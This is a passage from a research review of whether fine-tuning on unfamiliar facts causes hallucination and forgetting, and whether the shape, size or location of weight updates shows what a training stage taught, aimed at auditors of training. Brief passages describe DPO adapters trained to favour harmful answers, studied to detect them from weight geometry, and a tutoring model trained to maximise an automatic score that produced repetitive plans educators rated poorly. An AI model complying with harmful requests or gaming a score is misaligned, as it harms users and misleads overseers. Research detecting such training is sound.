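Several AI researchers had conjectured that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts causes more hallucinations (fluent but false answers), because the model learns to give answers for which it has no basis. Controlled experiments confirm that learning new facts can damage a model's existing knowledge, but the amount of damage depends on much more than how many facts the model learned. An auditor therefore cannot reliably infer that a training stage added knowledge from wrong answers to questions that the base model answered correctly.

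### Varying the share of unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on short questions about 12 relations, such as where a place is. They labeled each example with the SLiCK test and counted every category except Unknown as Known. They then varied the share of Unknown examples from 0 to 100%. They trained the model for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which time it reproduced every training answer. They also recorded when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 epochs. The test questions were about facts outside the training set, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

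The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones. When accuracy peaked, it had learned most of the Known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown examples from the training data made almost no difference to test accuracy at that point. After 50 epochs, the model trained with Unknown examples did clearly worse than the one trained without them, and the gap grew with the proportion of Unknown examples.

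A linear regression summarizes the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3·K − 8.3·U

K and U are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each divided by the size of the dataset. The equation explains 86% of the variance in test accuracy. In a dataset that is half Unknown, learning all the Unknown examples should lower test accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points. Measured accuracy for this mixture fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

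These averages include many test questions that the model could never answer, so they understate the damage to familiar facts. When the training set contained only Unknown examples, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% after 50 epochs. When it contained only HighlyKnown examples, accuracy on the same questions stayed above 98%.

The damage also extended to seven relations absent from the training data, although the coefficient for Unknown examples was smaller there, at −3.0. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a general habit of giving answers that were not based on what it knew. They then replaced the answers to Unknown examples with "I don't know". With this change, accuracy on the questions that the model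 answered, excluding "I don't know" replies, stayed at 61.8% from the peak to the end of training. This fits their explanation, but the change also removed every new fact from the data, so the facts themselves could have caused the damage.

### When the damage appears

Kaplan and colleagues followed the same process more closely in the Qwen2.5-1.5B run from the previous section, which used 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Throughout training, they tested the model on other HighlyKnown facts that were not in the training data. In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93%. The model then began to learn the Unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell to 78%. The fall stopped once the model had learned nearly all the new facts.

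In a second run that used only the known facts, held-out accuracy stayed high throughout and ended at 96%, so neither the format nor the extra training caused the drop in the first run. The pattern was the same in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where training on new facts lowered accuracy by 11–12 points. The loss was larger, at 18–19 points, for MaybeKnown facts, which these models had answered correctly only with some prompts.

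Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset in which facts are incidental. Accuracy on held-out known facts rose from 82% to 87% over the first three epochs, then fell to 80% by the fifth.

In these runs, the damage grew as the model learned the new facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that the damage came before most of the learning. They trained a small transformer from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer, and then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, when it had learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse with more new people. Fine-tuning on some of the original people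 caused no such loss.

The known facts in Kaplan and colleagues' training data do not fully explain the difference in timing. Zucchet and colleagues mixed biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning data, which reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial collapse. Their model was far smaller and had been trained only on biographies, so it may have been unusually prone to forgetting. Still, the experiment shows that a model can lose old facts before it learns new ones.

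Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also compare damage with learning in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the birth year, death year, university and major of 2,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned the model on half of these people and tested it on the other half, and kept another 1,000 people unknown to it. In each experiment, they replaced the fine-tuning facts for one attribute with facts about the unknown people.

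After training on new birth years, the model's accuracy on familiar ones was 25%, compared with 55% after training on known facts only. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by at most about three points. Across the four attributes, the model lost roughly half its accuracy on the attribute with new facts, whether training lasted 1, 3, 5 or 20 epochs. Nearly all of this loss occurred long before the model finished learning the new facts, since it could answer only about half of the new training questions after 3 epochs and over 95% after 20.

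Dang and colleagues compared training sets with the same number of unknown facts about an attribute, with and without known facts about that attribute. A few unknown facts did severe damage when they were the only facts about the attribute, but much less when known facts accompanied them. The overall share of unknown facts therefore does not fully predict the harm.

### Ten facts in a rank-1 adapter

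A low-rank update that teaches a model only a few facts can still seriously damage it. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter without Harming LLM?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each adapter on between 1 and 3,000 facts the model didn't know, and the model could recall at least 98% of them afterwards. They then tested it on about 21,000 questions, including 2,732 that the original model had always answered correctly.

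An adapter trained on one fact made the model fail completely on 5 of those 2,732 questions. With ten facts, it failed completely on 409 (15%), and with 100 facts, on 314. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also dropped sharply between one and ten facts and recovered slightly at 100. All these updates had rank 1 in each adapted matrix, so rank could not have distinguished the harmful updates from the nearly harmless one.

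The ten-fact model answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times in about 210,000 attempts, and it gave less than half as many different answers as the original model. Pletenev and colleagues found this collapse onto a few answers mainly in models trained on a small, mostly unknown set of facts. Their high learning rate, 0.001, may have made the collapse worse.

Training also reduced refusals. The original model declined to answer 15% of the questions, often writing that it could not find any information. It declined about 4% after training on a single fact and none after training on ten. Every training example was a question followed by a direct answer, so the model could have learned from the format alone to answer everything.

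The adapter had about 1.8 million trainable parameters, enough to store far more than 3,000 facts at the rates Tan and colleagues measured, so lack of space cannot explain the damage.

### Which new facts cause forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether models get worse at recalling old facts because the new ones are numerous or because they resemble the old ones. They gave some invented places names that combined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and gave others random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They kept the questions, countries and training procedure the same, and varied the number of new facts from 1,000 to a million.

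The model learned all the new facts in every condition. When those facts were about a million places with name-like names, accuracy on held-out facts about real places fell by 39 points. When the places had random identifiers instead, accuracy fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or random labels made little difference, so the effect came from the names of the places and not from the answers.

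To test for a graded effect, the researchers replaced one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of random identifiers. They used cosine similarity to compare the base model's internal representations of the new names with those of real cities. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The researchers then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind.

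| Names of the new places | Mean cosine with real cities, last layer | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The more the new names resembled real ones before training, the more the model forgot. The associative-memory account from the previous section gives a reason. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece adds a rank-one term, η(u_a − ū)kᵀ, to the memory, where k is the key for Bergadena. When someone asks about Milan, that term shifts the score of each answer y by

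η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

The angle brackets denote dot products. If the two keys overlap strongly, Milan's score for Greece also rises, and enough such terms can push it above the score for Italy. If the keys don't overlap, Milan's scores stay the same, however strongly the model learned the new fact.

Kaplan and colleagues present their account as qualitative, and it explains the direction of the effect better than its size. In their formula, the risk of forgetting an old fact rises with the number of new facts multiplied by their mean squared overlap with it. If the cosines in the table are the right measure of overlap, this product is at least 200,000 for a million random identifiers. For 10,000 name-like places it is at most 10,000, because no cosine is above 1. By the formula, the identifiers should therefore be more harmful, but they caused a loss of about 4 points,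 compared with 10.3 for the places. The mismatch may arise because internal representations share a large common component, which raises all the cosines without causing confusion between places.

### Why limiting the weight change does not prevent forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues could prevent most of the forgetting without preventing learning. Their method, self-distillation, first trains the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the format. A frozen copy of this model then serves as a teacher. Training continues on the mixture of known and unknown facts with a second term in the loss:

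loss = prediction loss + λ · KL(teacher, student)

The KL divergence measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's, and it is zero when they are identical. The prediction loss still rewards the new answer, while the KL term discourages other changes to the probabilities.

With this method, accuracy on held-out facts ended only about 2 points below its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. A KL term covering only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked about as well, with a drop of about 3 points in a test on 10,000 name-like places. A term covering 76 random tokens did not help, so the benefit came from protecting the probabilities of plausible competing answers.

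Self-distillation might have worked only because it made the update smaller, so the researchers also tried methods that restrict the weights directly. One penalizes the squared distance between the current weights and a copy saved early in training. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does the same but gives a larger penalty for changes to weights it estimates are important for known facts. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero. The table shows the best setting of each method.

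| Method | Held-out facts correct | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on weight distance | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

A stronger EWC penalty raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts. Restricting rank did not clearly protect held-out accuracy, since a rank-16 adapter ended at 81.4%, slightly below the rank-64 one.

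The algebra shows why the distance the weights move is a poor thing to penalize. The Frobenius norm of the term for Bergadena is η · ‖u_a − ū‖ · ‖k_Bergadena‖, which does not depend on Milan's key. A random identifier with a key of the same length and the same initial probabilities for its answer would add a term of the same size, but it would hardly change the output for Milan, while Bergadena's term would. A penalty on size treats the two terms alike, whereas a penalty on changes in output probabilities directly limits the effect on Milan.

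Update size is therefore a weak sign of harm to old facts. Two models whose updates have the same norm may have forgotten different amounts. Size still matters at the extremes, because an update of zero changes nothing and a severe enough limit on update size prevents both learning and forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues did not compare the norm of ΔW with forgetting in each run, so their evidence about update size is indirect.

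*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares changes in outputs and weights more directly as predictors of forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct with SFT and RL on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and measured forgetting as the drop on unrelated benchmarks. The KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models on the new task accounted for 71% of the variance in forgetting, and for 96% in a small image classifier that they could train to convergence many times. The size of the weight change, its sparsity and the rank of the gradients did not track forgetting consistently. These benchmarks test general abilities more than individual facts, but the result is consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' conclusion that changes in output predict harm better than changes in weights.

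Longer training can also increase both the size of the weight update and the harm. In a continued-pretraining experiment, Dang and colleagues cut the batch size from 16 to 1, which gave the model many more update steps on the same data. Training on new birth years reduced accuracy on familiar ones from 66% to 56% with the larger batch, and from 42% to 2% with the smaller one. More steps usually produce a larger update, so someone comparing only these two runs might conclude that update size indicates damage, even though both models had trained on the same facts.

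### Copied guessing, limited capacity or interference

Limited capacity is the weakest of the three main explanations for hallucination after fine-tuning. A million new facts about name-like places displaced more old facts than a million about random identifiers did. If the cause were a full model, both sets should have displaced about as many. Interference between similar representations explains both this difference and the graded effect of similarity much better.

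Dang and colleagues found further evidence of interference. They wrote variants of their questions that shared either the wording or the meaning of a task trained on unknown facts. Accuracy fell by 17–19% on variants with similar wording, even when the meaning differed, but by only 6–7% on variants with different wording, even when the meaning was the same.

Dang and colleagues disagree with Zucchet and colleagues about where the interference occurs. Dang's group found that training on unknown facts made the model attend less to the person's name in a question, and that restricting changes to the output of the attention layers reduced the damage. Zucchet's group found that attention patterns barely changed. They also reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with no attention layers, which suggests that the interference occurs in the MLP matrices. This matters for weight signatures based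 on location, because the same kind of damage might appear in different matrices in different models.

The third explanation is that the model copies the behavior of answering regardless of what it knows. Kaplan and colleagues argue against it because training on random identifiers also taught the model to answer questions about unknown places, yet caused almost no forgetting. This is strong evidence about the facts they tested, all of which the model knew well. But a habit of guessing should mainly affect questions the model can't answer correctly, where it would replace refusals with false statements. The experiment did not measure that change.

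Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, studied such questions with real instruction data. They divided the answers in a dataset of 3,468 conversations into separate claims and asked the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, five questions about each factual claim. By their test, the base model could not consistently recall about 20% of these claims. Another model rewrote the training answers without those claims.

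They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people. The model trained on the original answers refused 4 requests, and 36% of its claims were correct. The model trained on the rewritten answers refused 252, and 56% of its claims were correct. Almost all the refusals were for people about whom the other model had invented claims. The number of correct claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Becker and colleagues describe the gain in accuracy as a more cautious response policy rather than better knowledge.

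This supports the copying explanation, with one reservation. If removing the unknown claims left too little of an answer, the rewriting model could replace it with a refusal. The fine-tuned model may therefore have learned to refuse from explicit examples, in addition to no longer seeing unsupported claims.

Interference and copying can occur together, since interference makes a model wrong about facts it used to recall, while copying makes it answer when it should decline. Gekhman and colleagues' results probably reflect both, because the damage was greatest on the relations in the training data but extended to other relations.

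### What wrong answers reveal about added facts

A model can gain many facts without hallucinating noticeably more. The million random identifiers were new knowledge, but a test of old facts would have barely detected them. Real datasets with similar content, such as part numbers or account codes, might be equally hard to detect, although nobody in these studies tested them. A developer who used self-distillation could hide even name-like facts from such a test.

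An increase in wrong answers also doesn't prove that the model learned anything. In one of Kaplan and colleagues' runs, training only on HighlyKnown facts reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown ones from about 16% to under 5%, even though the data contained no new facts. The researchers suggest that training on easy facts made the model worse at retrieving those it could barely recall.

A model that answers wrongly may also still have the old fact in its weights. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts, then on a smaller set of known facts, which made up 20% of the data. Accuracy on familiar facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Accuracy also recovered substantially for attributes that the final set did not cover, so the model had not simply relearned the answers, but had kept much of the knowledge and lost access to it.

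Newly correct answers can also be misleading. After Pletenev and colleagues taught their model ten facts, it always correctly answered 111 questions that it had never answered correctly before, so at least 101 of them were about facts outside the training set. In about a fifth of the cases, the original model had refused to answer. Someone who saw only the scores before and after might count all 111 as added knowledge.

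The kinds of questions a model gets wrong are more informative than the number of errors. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, training on new birth years mainly damaged answers about birth years, and training on new universities mainly damaged answers about universities. If accuracy falls on only one kind of question, an auditor has reason to look for new facts of that kind. The auditor must still ask the model about those facts, using several prompts, and compare its answers with the base model's.

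## Matched training runs: does the update's shape depend on what was taught?

If the shape of an update shows what training taught, two runs that differ only in their data should produce updates of different shapes. The most careful comparison found that training on instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code produces updates of similar shape. Experiments on facts are rarer. In the one direct comparison with other tasks, the fact update had the lowest rank, contrary to the usual expectation.

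### Instructions, Wikipedia articles and code

Altaf fine-tuned two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of data:

- 10,000 instructions with answers, from a cleaned version of Alpaca
- Wikipedia articles
- Python files
- the same Wikipedia articles with the words of each in random order

All runs on a given model used the same optimizer settings and made three passes over about the same number of tokens, roughly 1.7 million for Qwen and 1.9 million for SmolLM2. Altaf kept the weights in 32-bit format so rounding could not erase small changes. Altaf also repeated the first three runs with a different random seed and a different sample of data to see how much the measures vary by chance.

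The table gives the stable rank of each update as a share of the maximum possible rank, averaged over all attention and MLP matrices.

| Matrix measured | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Update from instructions | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Update from Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Update from code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Update from code, longer run | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Update from scrambled Wikipedia | 0.042 | 0.009 |
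| Pretrained weights | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| Noise | 0.436 | 0.354 |

On Qwen, the values for instructions, Wikipedia and code are within 0.005 of each other, and none of the differences is statistically clear. On SmolLM2, code gave the least concentrated update and Wikipedia the most. These gaps are far larger than the changes from using a second seed, which were at most 0.0003. But the instruction update lies between the other two, so no cutoff on stable rank could separate instruction tuning from training on plain documents.

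The length of training also changed the update's shape. Python files are long, so the first code run on Qwen used up its tokens in about 680 steps, compared with 1,840 for instructions. Altaf then trained a second code model for about as many steps as the instruction model, using about 2.7 times as many tokens as the first code run. Its stable rank was 0.020 higher than the first code model's, a gap about five times the largest difference between the three kinds of data on Qwen. Someone who didn't know how long each run lasted could easily mistake the effect of extra training for a difference in content.

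The size of the update was no better a guide to what was taught. On Qwen, the norm of the update was 10.4 for instructions, 12.1 for Wikipedia and 12.3 for scrambled Wikipedia. A model can learn little from scrambled text beyond word frequencies, yet training on it moved the weights as far as training on real articles. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch, in which 24 steps on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples. Geometry suggests why, since 24 equal steps in one direction end 24 step lengths from the start, while 24 steps in unrelated directions end only about √24, or 4.9, step lengths away. Real steps are neither perfectly aligned nor completely unrelated, so the actual gap should be smaller.

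The three kinds of data also gave similar stable ranks for each type of matrix in Qwen. For example, the ranks ranged from 0.031 to 0.032 for query matrices and from 0.227 to 0.251 for value matrices. The averages for each quarter of the network's depth were similar too.

### Why counting measures and stable rank disagree

How far an update appears to be from noise depends on the rank measure. Qwen's instruction update was below noise by 2% on the threshold count, 12% on the effective rank, about 25% on the 90% energy rank, about 50% on the participation ratio and 78% on the stable rank.

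The measures disagree because these updates have a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. In the instruction update, the strongest direction held 4.2% of a matrix's energy on average, compared with 0.6% in noise, but most of the energy was in the tail. For example, if one direction in an 896 × 896 update holds 5% of the energy and the other 895 share the rest equally, the stable rank is 1/0.05 = 20, or 2% of the maximum. The threshold count is 896, the effective rank about 889 and the 90% energy rank 802. A researcher could correctly call this update nearly full-rank or highly concentrated, depending on the measure.

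Real updates have more than one strong direction. When Altaf removed the strongest direction from every matrix, the stable rank of the instruction update rose only to 0.126, far below the 0.440 for noise treated the same way. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) found the same combination of strong directions and a long tail in 12 settings covering DPO and GRPO on Qwen and Llama models. Because this shape appears after so many kinds of training, it can't show which kind produced an update.

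Neither type of measure seems well suited to detecting a modest number of new facts. If unrelated facts each add a weak direction, the threshold count can barely rise because it is already near its maximum. Stable rank would also change little as long as the new directions hold little energy compared with the strongest one.

### The most concentrated update came from scrambled text

Training on scrambled Wikipedia gave the lowest stable rank in both models and in every type of matrix. On SmolLM2, a single direction held 21% of the update's energy on average. This counts against the idea that low rank indicates changed behavior, because the scrambled text contained neither a useful behavior nor readable facts.

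The algebra for dispositions suggests a possible explanation for why scrambled text stands out. When word order is random, a model can do little better than predict common words everywhere, so every position pushes the output in roughly the same direction, and these pushes add up to a matrix of roughly rank one. Altaf tested this by checking whether the strongest direction in each layer's last MLP matrix favored frequent tokens. In the last third of the network it often did, with an average correlation of 0.33 for scrambled text. But the instruction and code updates showed the same tendency, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.19, so it does not explain the difference, and the cause remains unknown.

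### Different data, different directions

Two updates can have the same shape but point in different directions. Altaf compared directions in two ways. The overlap measure is how much of the space spanned by each update's 16 strongest output directions is shared, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Random directions give 0.02 to 0.04. The signed cosine treats each update as one long vector and is negative if the two point in opposite directions.

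| Updates compared | Overlap, Qwen | Overlap, SmolLM2 | Cosine, Qwen | Cosine, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data, different seeds | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 | 0.08–0.19 | 0.33–0.42 |
| Instructions, Wikipedia or code against each other | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.003–0.006 | 0.003–0.004 |
| Wikipedia against scrambled Wikipedia | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Updates from different kinds of data share fewer top directions than updates from different seeds, probably because of how gradients add up. Rank-one terms that recur across thousands of examples build strong directions, while terms specific to one example stay weak. Two samples of Wikipedia contain different articles but the same encyclopedic phrasing and layout, so their strong directions partly agree, whereas Python has other regularities. Some overlap remains between any two runs, probably because fine-tuning a given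 model uses certain directions whatever the text. The updates themselves still do not agree, since the cosines between them are near zero.

The two Wikipedia runs shared only about 1% of their training rows, yet the cosine between their updates was 0.08 on Qwen and 0.33 on SmolLM2. Facts from particular articles can hardly explain this agreement. The part of an update that recurs across runs therefore seems to reflect the type of text more than its specific content, and any facts learned from single articles are more likely to be in the rest of the update.

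### Real and meaningless preferences

Altaf also tested whether DPO gives the weight update a recognizable shape. One run trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model on 10,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A control run used the same pairs but swapped the two answers in a random half of them, so there was no consistent preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model favored the preferred answer 65% of the time and the control 51%, which is about chance.

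The real run and the control produced updates that were nearly identical in size and shape. Both updates had a norm of 1.37, and their stable ranks were 0.053 and 0.055. The overlap measure did not distinguish them either, since the real run overlapped with the control by 0.27 and with a second real run with a different seed by 0.28.

The signed cosine did separate the real runs from the control, because swapping the answers in a pair changes the sign of its contribution without changing the directions it uses. The cosine was 0.084 between the two real runs and 0.001 between the second real run and the control. In both comparisons, the runs shared 16% of their pairs, but about half of those pairs were reversed in the control, so their contributions would tend to cancel. Some of the agreement between the real runs may therefore come from the shared pairs rather than from a general preference.

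Paul (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about shape in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*. Paul used DPO to train rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the same settings but different preferences reversed, so that eight learned to prefer harmful answers and six to prefer unhelpful ones. In a preliminary test on six adapters, features such as stable rank and effective rank separated the two groups perfectly, while the size of the update did worse than chance. A classifier that also used the updates' directions later separated the groups perfectly on a test set of five.

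The two studies are compatible. Altaf averaged one measure over a whole model, whereas Paul gave a classifier separate measurements from 56 matrices and labeled examples of each group. Perfect separation is easier with so many measurements and so few adapters. All the DPO adapters used one random seed and 200 training examples, so those within a group differed mainly in how long they had trained. The classifier may have learned to recognize two particular datasets rather than two kinds of preference.

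It also failed on adapters that Paul built without gradient training, directly from steering vectors (directions in a model's activations that change its behavior). A classifier trained to tell harmful or unhelpful DPO adapters from healthy ones rated every steering adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter. Both of Paul's DPO groups learned behaviors, so the result doesn't show whether shape can distinguish behavior from knowledge.

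### Facts, medical questions and database queries

Altaf's experiments do not isolate the effect of new knowledge. Altaf did not test which facts the models learned from the Wikipedia run, and both models may have seen many of the articles in pretraining. The instruction data also contained facts. The similarity between the Wikipedia and instruction updates therefore shows that training on two kinds of text can produce updates of the same shape, but not that learning new facts and learning new behavior do.

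Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning*, come closer to a direct test. They fully fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on each of three tasks. The fact task used the false statements in CounterFact, the medical task used multiple-choice exam questions, and the SQL task required the model to turn ordinary questions into database queries. The table summarizes the updates to 196 attention and MLP matrices for each task.

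| | Facts | Medical | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 446 | 778 | 730 |
| Stable rank | 20.9 | 44.6 | 70.4 |
| Energy outside the 128 strongest directions | 45% | 64% | 60% |
| Size relative to the original weights | 3.4% | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

The fact update had the lowest rank by both measures. All three updates were far more concentrated than noise, which would have a stable rank of about 384 in this model's square matrices and 768 in its MLP matrices.

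Tang and colleagues had set out to test the opposite idea, that facts require many directions. They considered it because full fine-tuning had scored at least four points higher than LoRA on facts, at every adapter rank and on all three models they tried. Before analyzing the updates, they chose to compare the share of energy that the fact and SQL updates had outside their 128 strongest directions. Matrix by matrix, the fact update's share was typically 11 percentage points lower. The gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA also shrank when they repeated the fact task with five seeds on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Full fine-tuning averaged only 0.7 points more than a rank-128 adapter, well within the variation between seeds.

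They then kept only the strongest directions of each update and tested the models again.

| Model tested | Facts | Medical | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 16.9% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| With the 8 strongest directions per matrix | 58.4% | 50.3% | 47.2% |
| With the 128 strongest | 70.0% | 54.0% | 73.1% |
| With the full update | 75.0% | 55.4% | 74.8% |

Keeping only eight directions per matrix preserved about 71% of the improvement on facts and about half of the improvement on medical questions, but it left the model worse at SQL than before fine-tuning. Reducing the full update to 128 directions lowered the score on facts by 4.9 points, compared with 1.4 and 1.7 on the other two tasks, but the loss on facts was the smallest as a share of the total improvement. A direction's energy therefore does not show how much it matters to the task.

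These results don't establish low rank as a sign of factual training, because the three runs differed in more than content. The medical run used half the learning rate of the others, and the SQL update was almost twice as large as the fact update. The runs probably also differed greatly in length. In later experiments, two passes over the 21,919 facts took 1,370 steps, while two passes over the medical questions took 11,428 on a larger model. Altaf's longer code run had a higher stable rank than the shorter one, so brief training may partly explain the fact update's low rank. Tang and colleagues also measured only one model per task. However, Altaf's stable ranks varied very little across seeds, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a two- to threefold difference.

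The fact score is also a weak test of knowledge because it counts a fact as learned if the model gives the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one. Training could achieve this by making the true answer less likely, even if the model never gives the new answer when asked. Many CounterFact statements also share answers from common categories, such as countries and languages. Facts that share an answer can share an output direction, which may have kept the rank low. Tang and colleagues did not test a set of facts with unrelated answers, such as random identifiers.

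### One edited fact and ten

Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, had full control over what their model knew. They trained a 31-million-parameter transformer from scratch on invented facts about 120,000 subjects. Each subject had six relationships, such as an employer or a home town would be for a person, and each relationship had one of 400 possible values. The model recalled about 95% of the facts. The researchers then fine-tuned all its weights to make one of four changes:

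- change one fact
- change ten facts that had the same value to the same new value
- change ten facts with different values to ten different new values
- make the model give one fixed value for a whole relationship, whatever the subject

They measured rank as the number of directions needed to capture 95% of an update. The rank was below 40 out of a possible 256 for one changed fact, and much higher for the other three changes, especially in the MLP matrices.

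This is weaker evidence than it first seems that more facts require more directions, because the ten identical changes also gave a high-rank update. In the associative-memory algebra, those changes need only one direction, since they all replace the same old value with the same new one. The fixed answer for a whole relationship is closer to a behavior than to a set of facts, and it should also need few directions in the algebra. But it too gave a high-rank update, and it lowered the model's accuracy on other facts to between 70% and 80%.

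Some of the update's rank may also have come from the experiment's design. Iofinova and Alistarh mixed each edit with unchanged facts to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. The training set for one edit had about 875 sentences, of which 250 stated the new fact. The set for ten edits was ten times as large, and each run made one pass through its set. The ten-edit run therefore had about ten times as many steps and ten times as many unchanged facts, and either increase could have added directions to the update that the edits did not require.

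The measured rank also changed when the researchers trained only some of the layers. With fewer trainable layers, the rank for a single edit rose by up to 27%. For the other three changes it fell, in some cases by a factor of ten, and edits of ten facts could still succeed. With LoRA, rank 32 was enough for one edit or ten identical ones, while ten different edits needed rank 64. The rank needed with LoRA thus increased with the variety of the new facts, unlike the measured rank after full fine-tuning. Iofinova and Alistarh conclude that the measured rank of a full update is a poor guide to the rank an edit requires.

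### When the change falls in the output matrix

The location of weight changes could still distinguish knowledge from behavior if the two kinds of training changed different parts of a model. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained 1,070 models from 12 base models and ten datasets. The weights changed most in the upper layers, but the amount of change in the middle layers, about 60% through the network, correlated most strongly with improvements in test scores. These results combine instruction, coding, mathematics and question-answering data, so they do not show whether training on factual data changes different layers.

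In an experiment on AI tutoring, almost all of the weight change was in a single matrix. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, designed an automatic score for how well a teaching plan fits a student, then trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-32B on 589 plans that maximized it. Each plan had five activities. The score was computed separately for each activity, so the best plan repeated the same choices five times. The training answers described these choices with phrases from a fixed bank of 100.

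The adapters covered all the linear matrices, including the output matrix, which converts the model's final internal state into a score for each possible next token. Between 75% and 93% of the update's energy was in that matrix, depending on the adapter's rank. Per weight, the change there was 18 to 30 times larger than in any transformer layer. The trained model repeated one choice across all five activities in every plan, and 748 of the 750 descriptions the researchers checked were copied word for word from the phrase bank. Trained educators rated the new plans much lower than the originals, even though the automatic score had risen.

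Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz interpret this as a shallow change, in which the model learned to produce certain phrases without changing how it reasons about students. They support this with four more adapters, trained on plans that corrected only one type of choice and kept the original variety in the rest. The output matrix held 66% to 80% of the energy in three of these adapters and 41% in the fourth. They argue that more varied answers forced more of the change into the layers before the output.

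Training length could explain much of the same pattern. The adapter with the 41% share trained on 52 examples, or 156 steps, while the rank-8 adapter for the repetitive plans trained for 1,767 steps. The researchers also trained each adapter once, without fixing the random seed. No adapter in the experiment learned facts about the world, so the results can't show whether factual training would have changed the output matrix less. Altaf froze that matrix, and Tang and colleagues left it out of their analysis, so neither comparison could have detected a difference there.

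## Released checkpoints: what each training stage changes

Some developers publish a checkpoint after each training stage, so anyone can measure how that stage changed the weights. These updates come from full-scale training, but successive stages differ in data, method, learning rate and length all at once. The size of an update depends mostly on the learning rate and the number of steps. SFT and RL updates also differ in other ways, but researchers have traced those differences to the training method rather than to what the model learned.

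### How far each stage moves the weights

Altaf measured 13 released pairs of models. Three are the post-training stages of OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose training data is public. Each of the other ten pairs a base model with its chat version, or with a specialist model that the developer trained on far more data, mostly code or mathematics. In the table, stable rank is a fraction of its maximum, and noise would give 0.34 to 0.43.

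| Update | Size relative to the weights | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT | 9.8% | 0.080 |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO | 0.4% | 0.012 |
| OLMo 2 1B, RL | 0.3% | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, chat version | 7.8% | 0.280 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, code specialist | 89% | 0.194 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat version | 1.2% | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, code specialist | 92% | 0.191 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, math specialist | 156% | 0.200 |

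In OLMo 2, SFT accounts for almost all of the difference between the base and final models. The specialists' weights changed much more than the chat models' did. An update of 156% is larger than the original weights, and the cosine between each specialist's weights and its base model's is 0.20 to 0.60, compared with at least 0.99 for the chat models.

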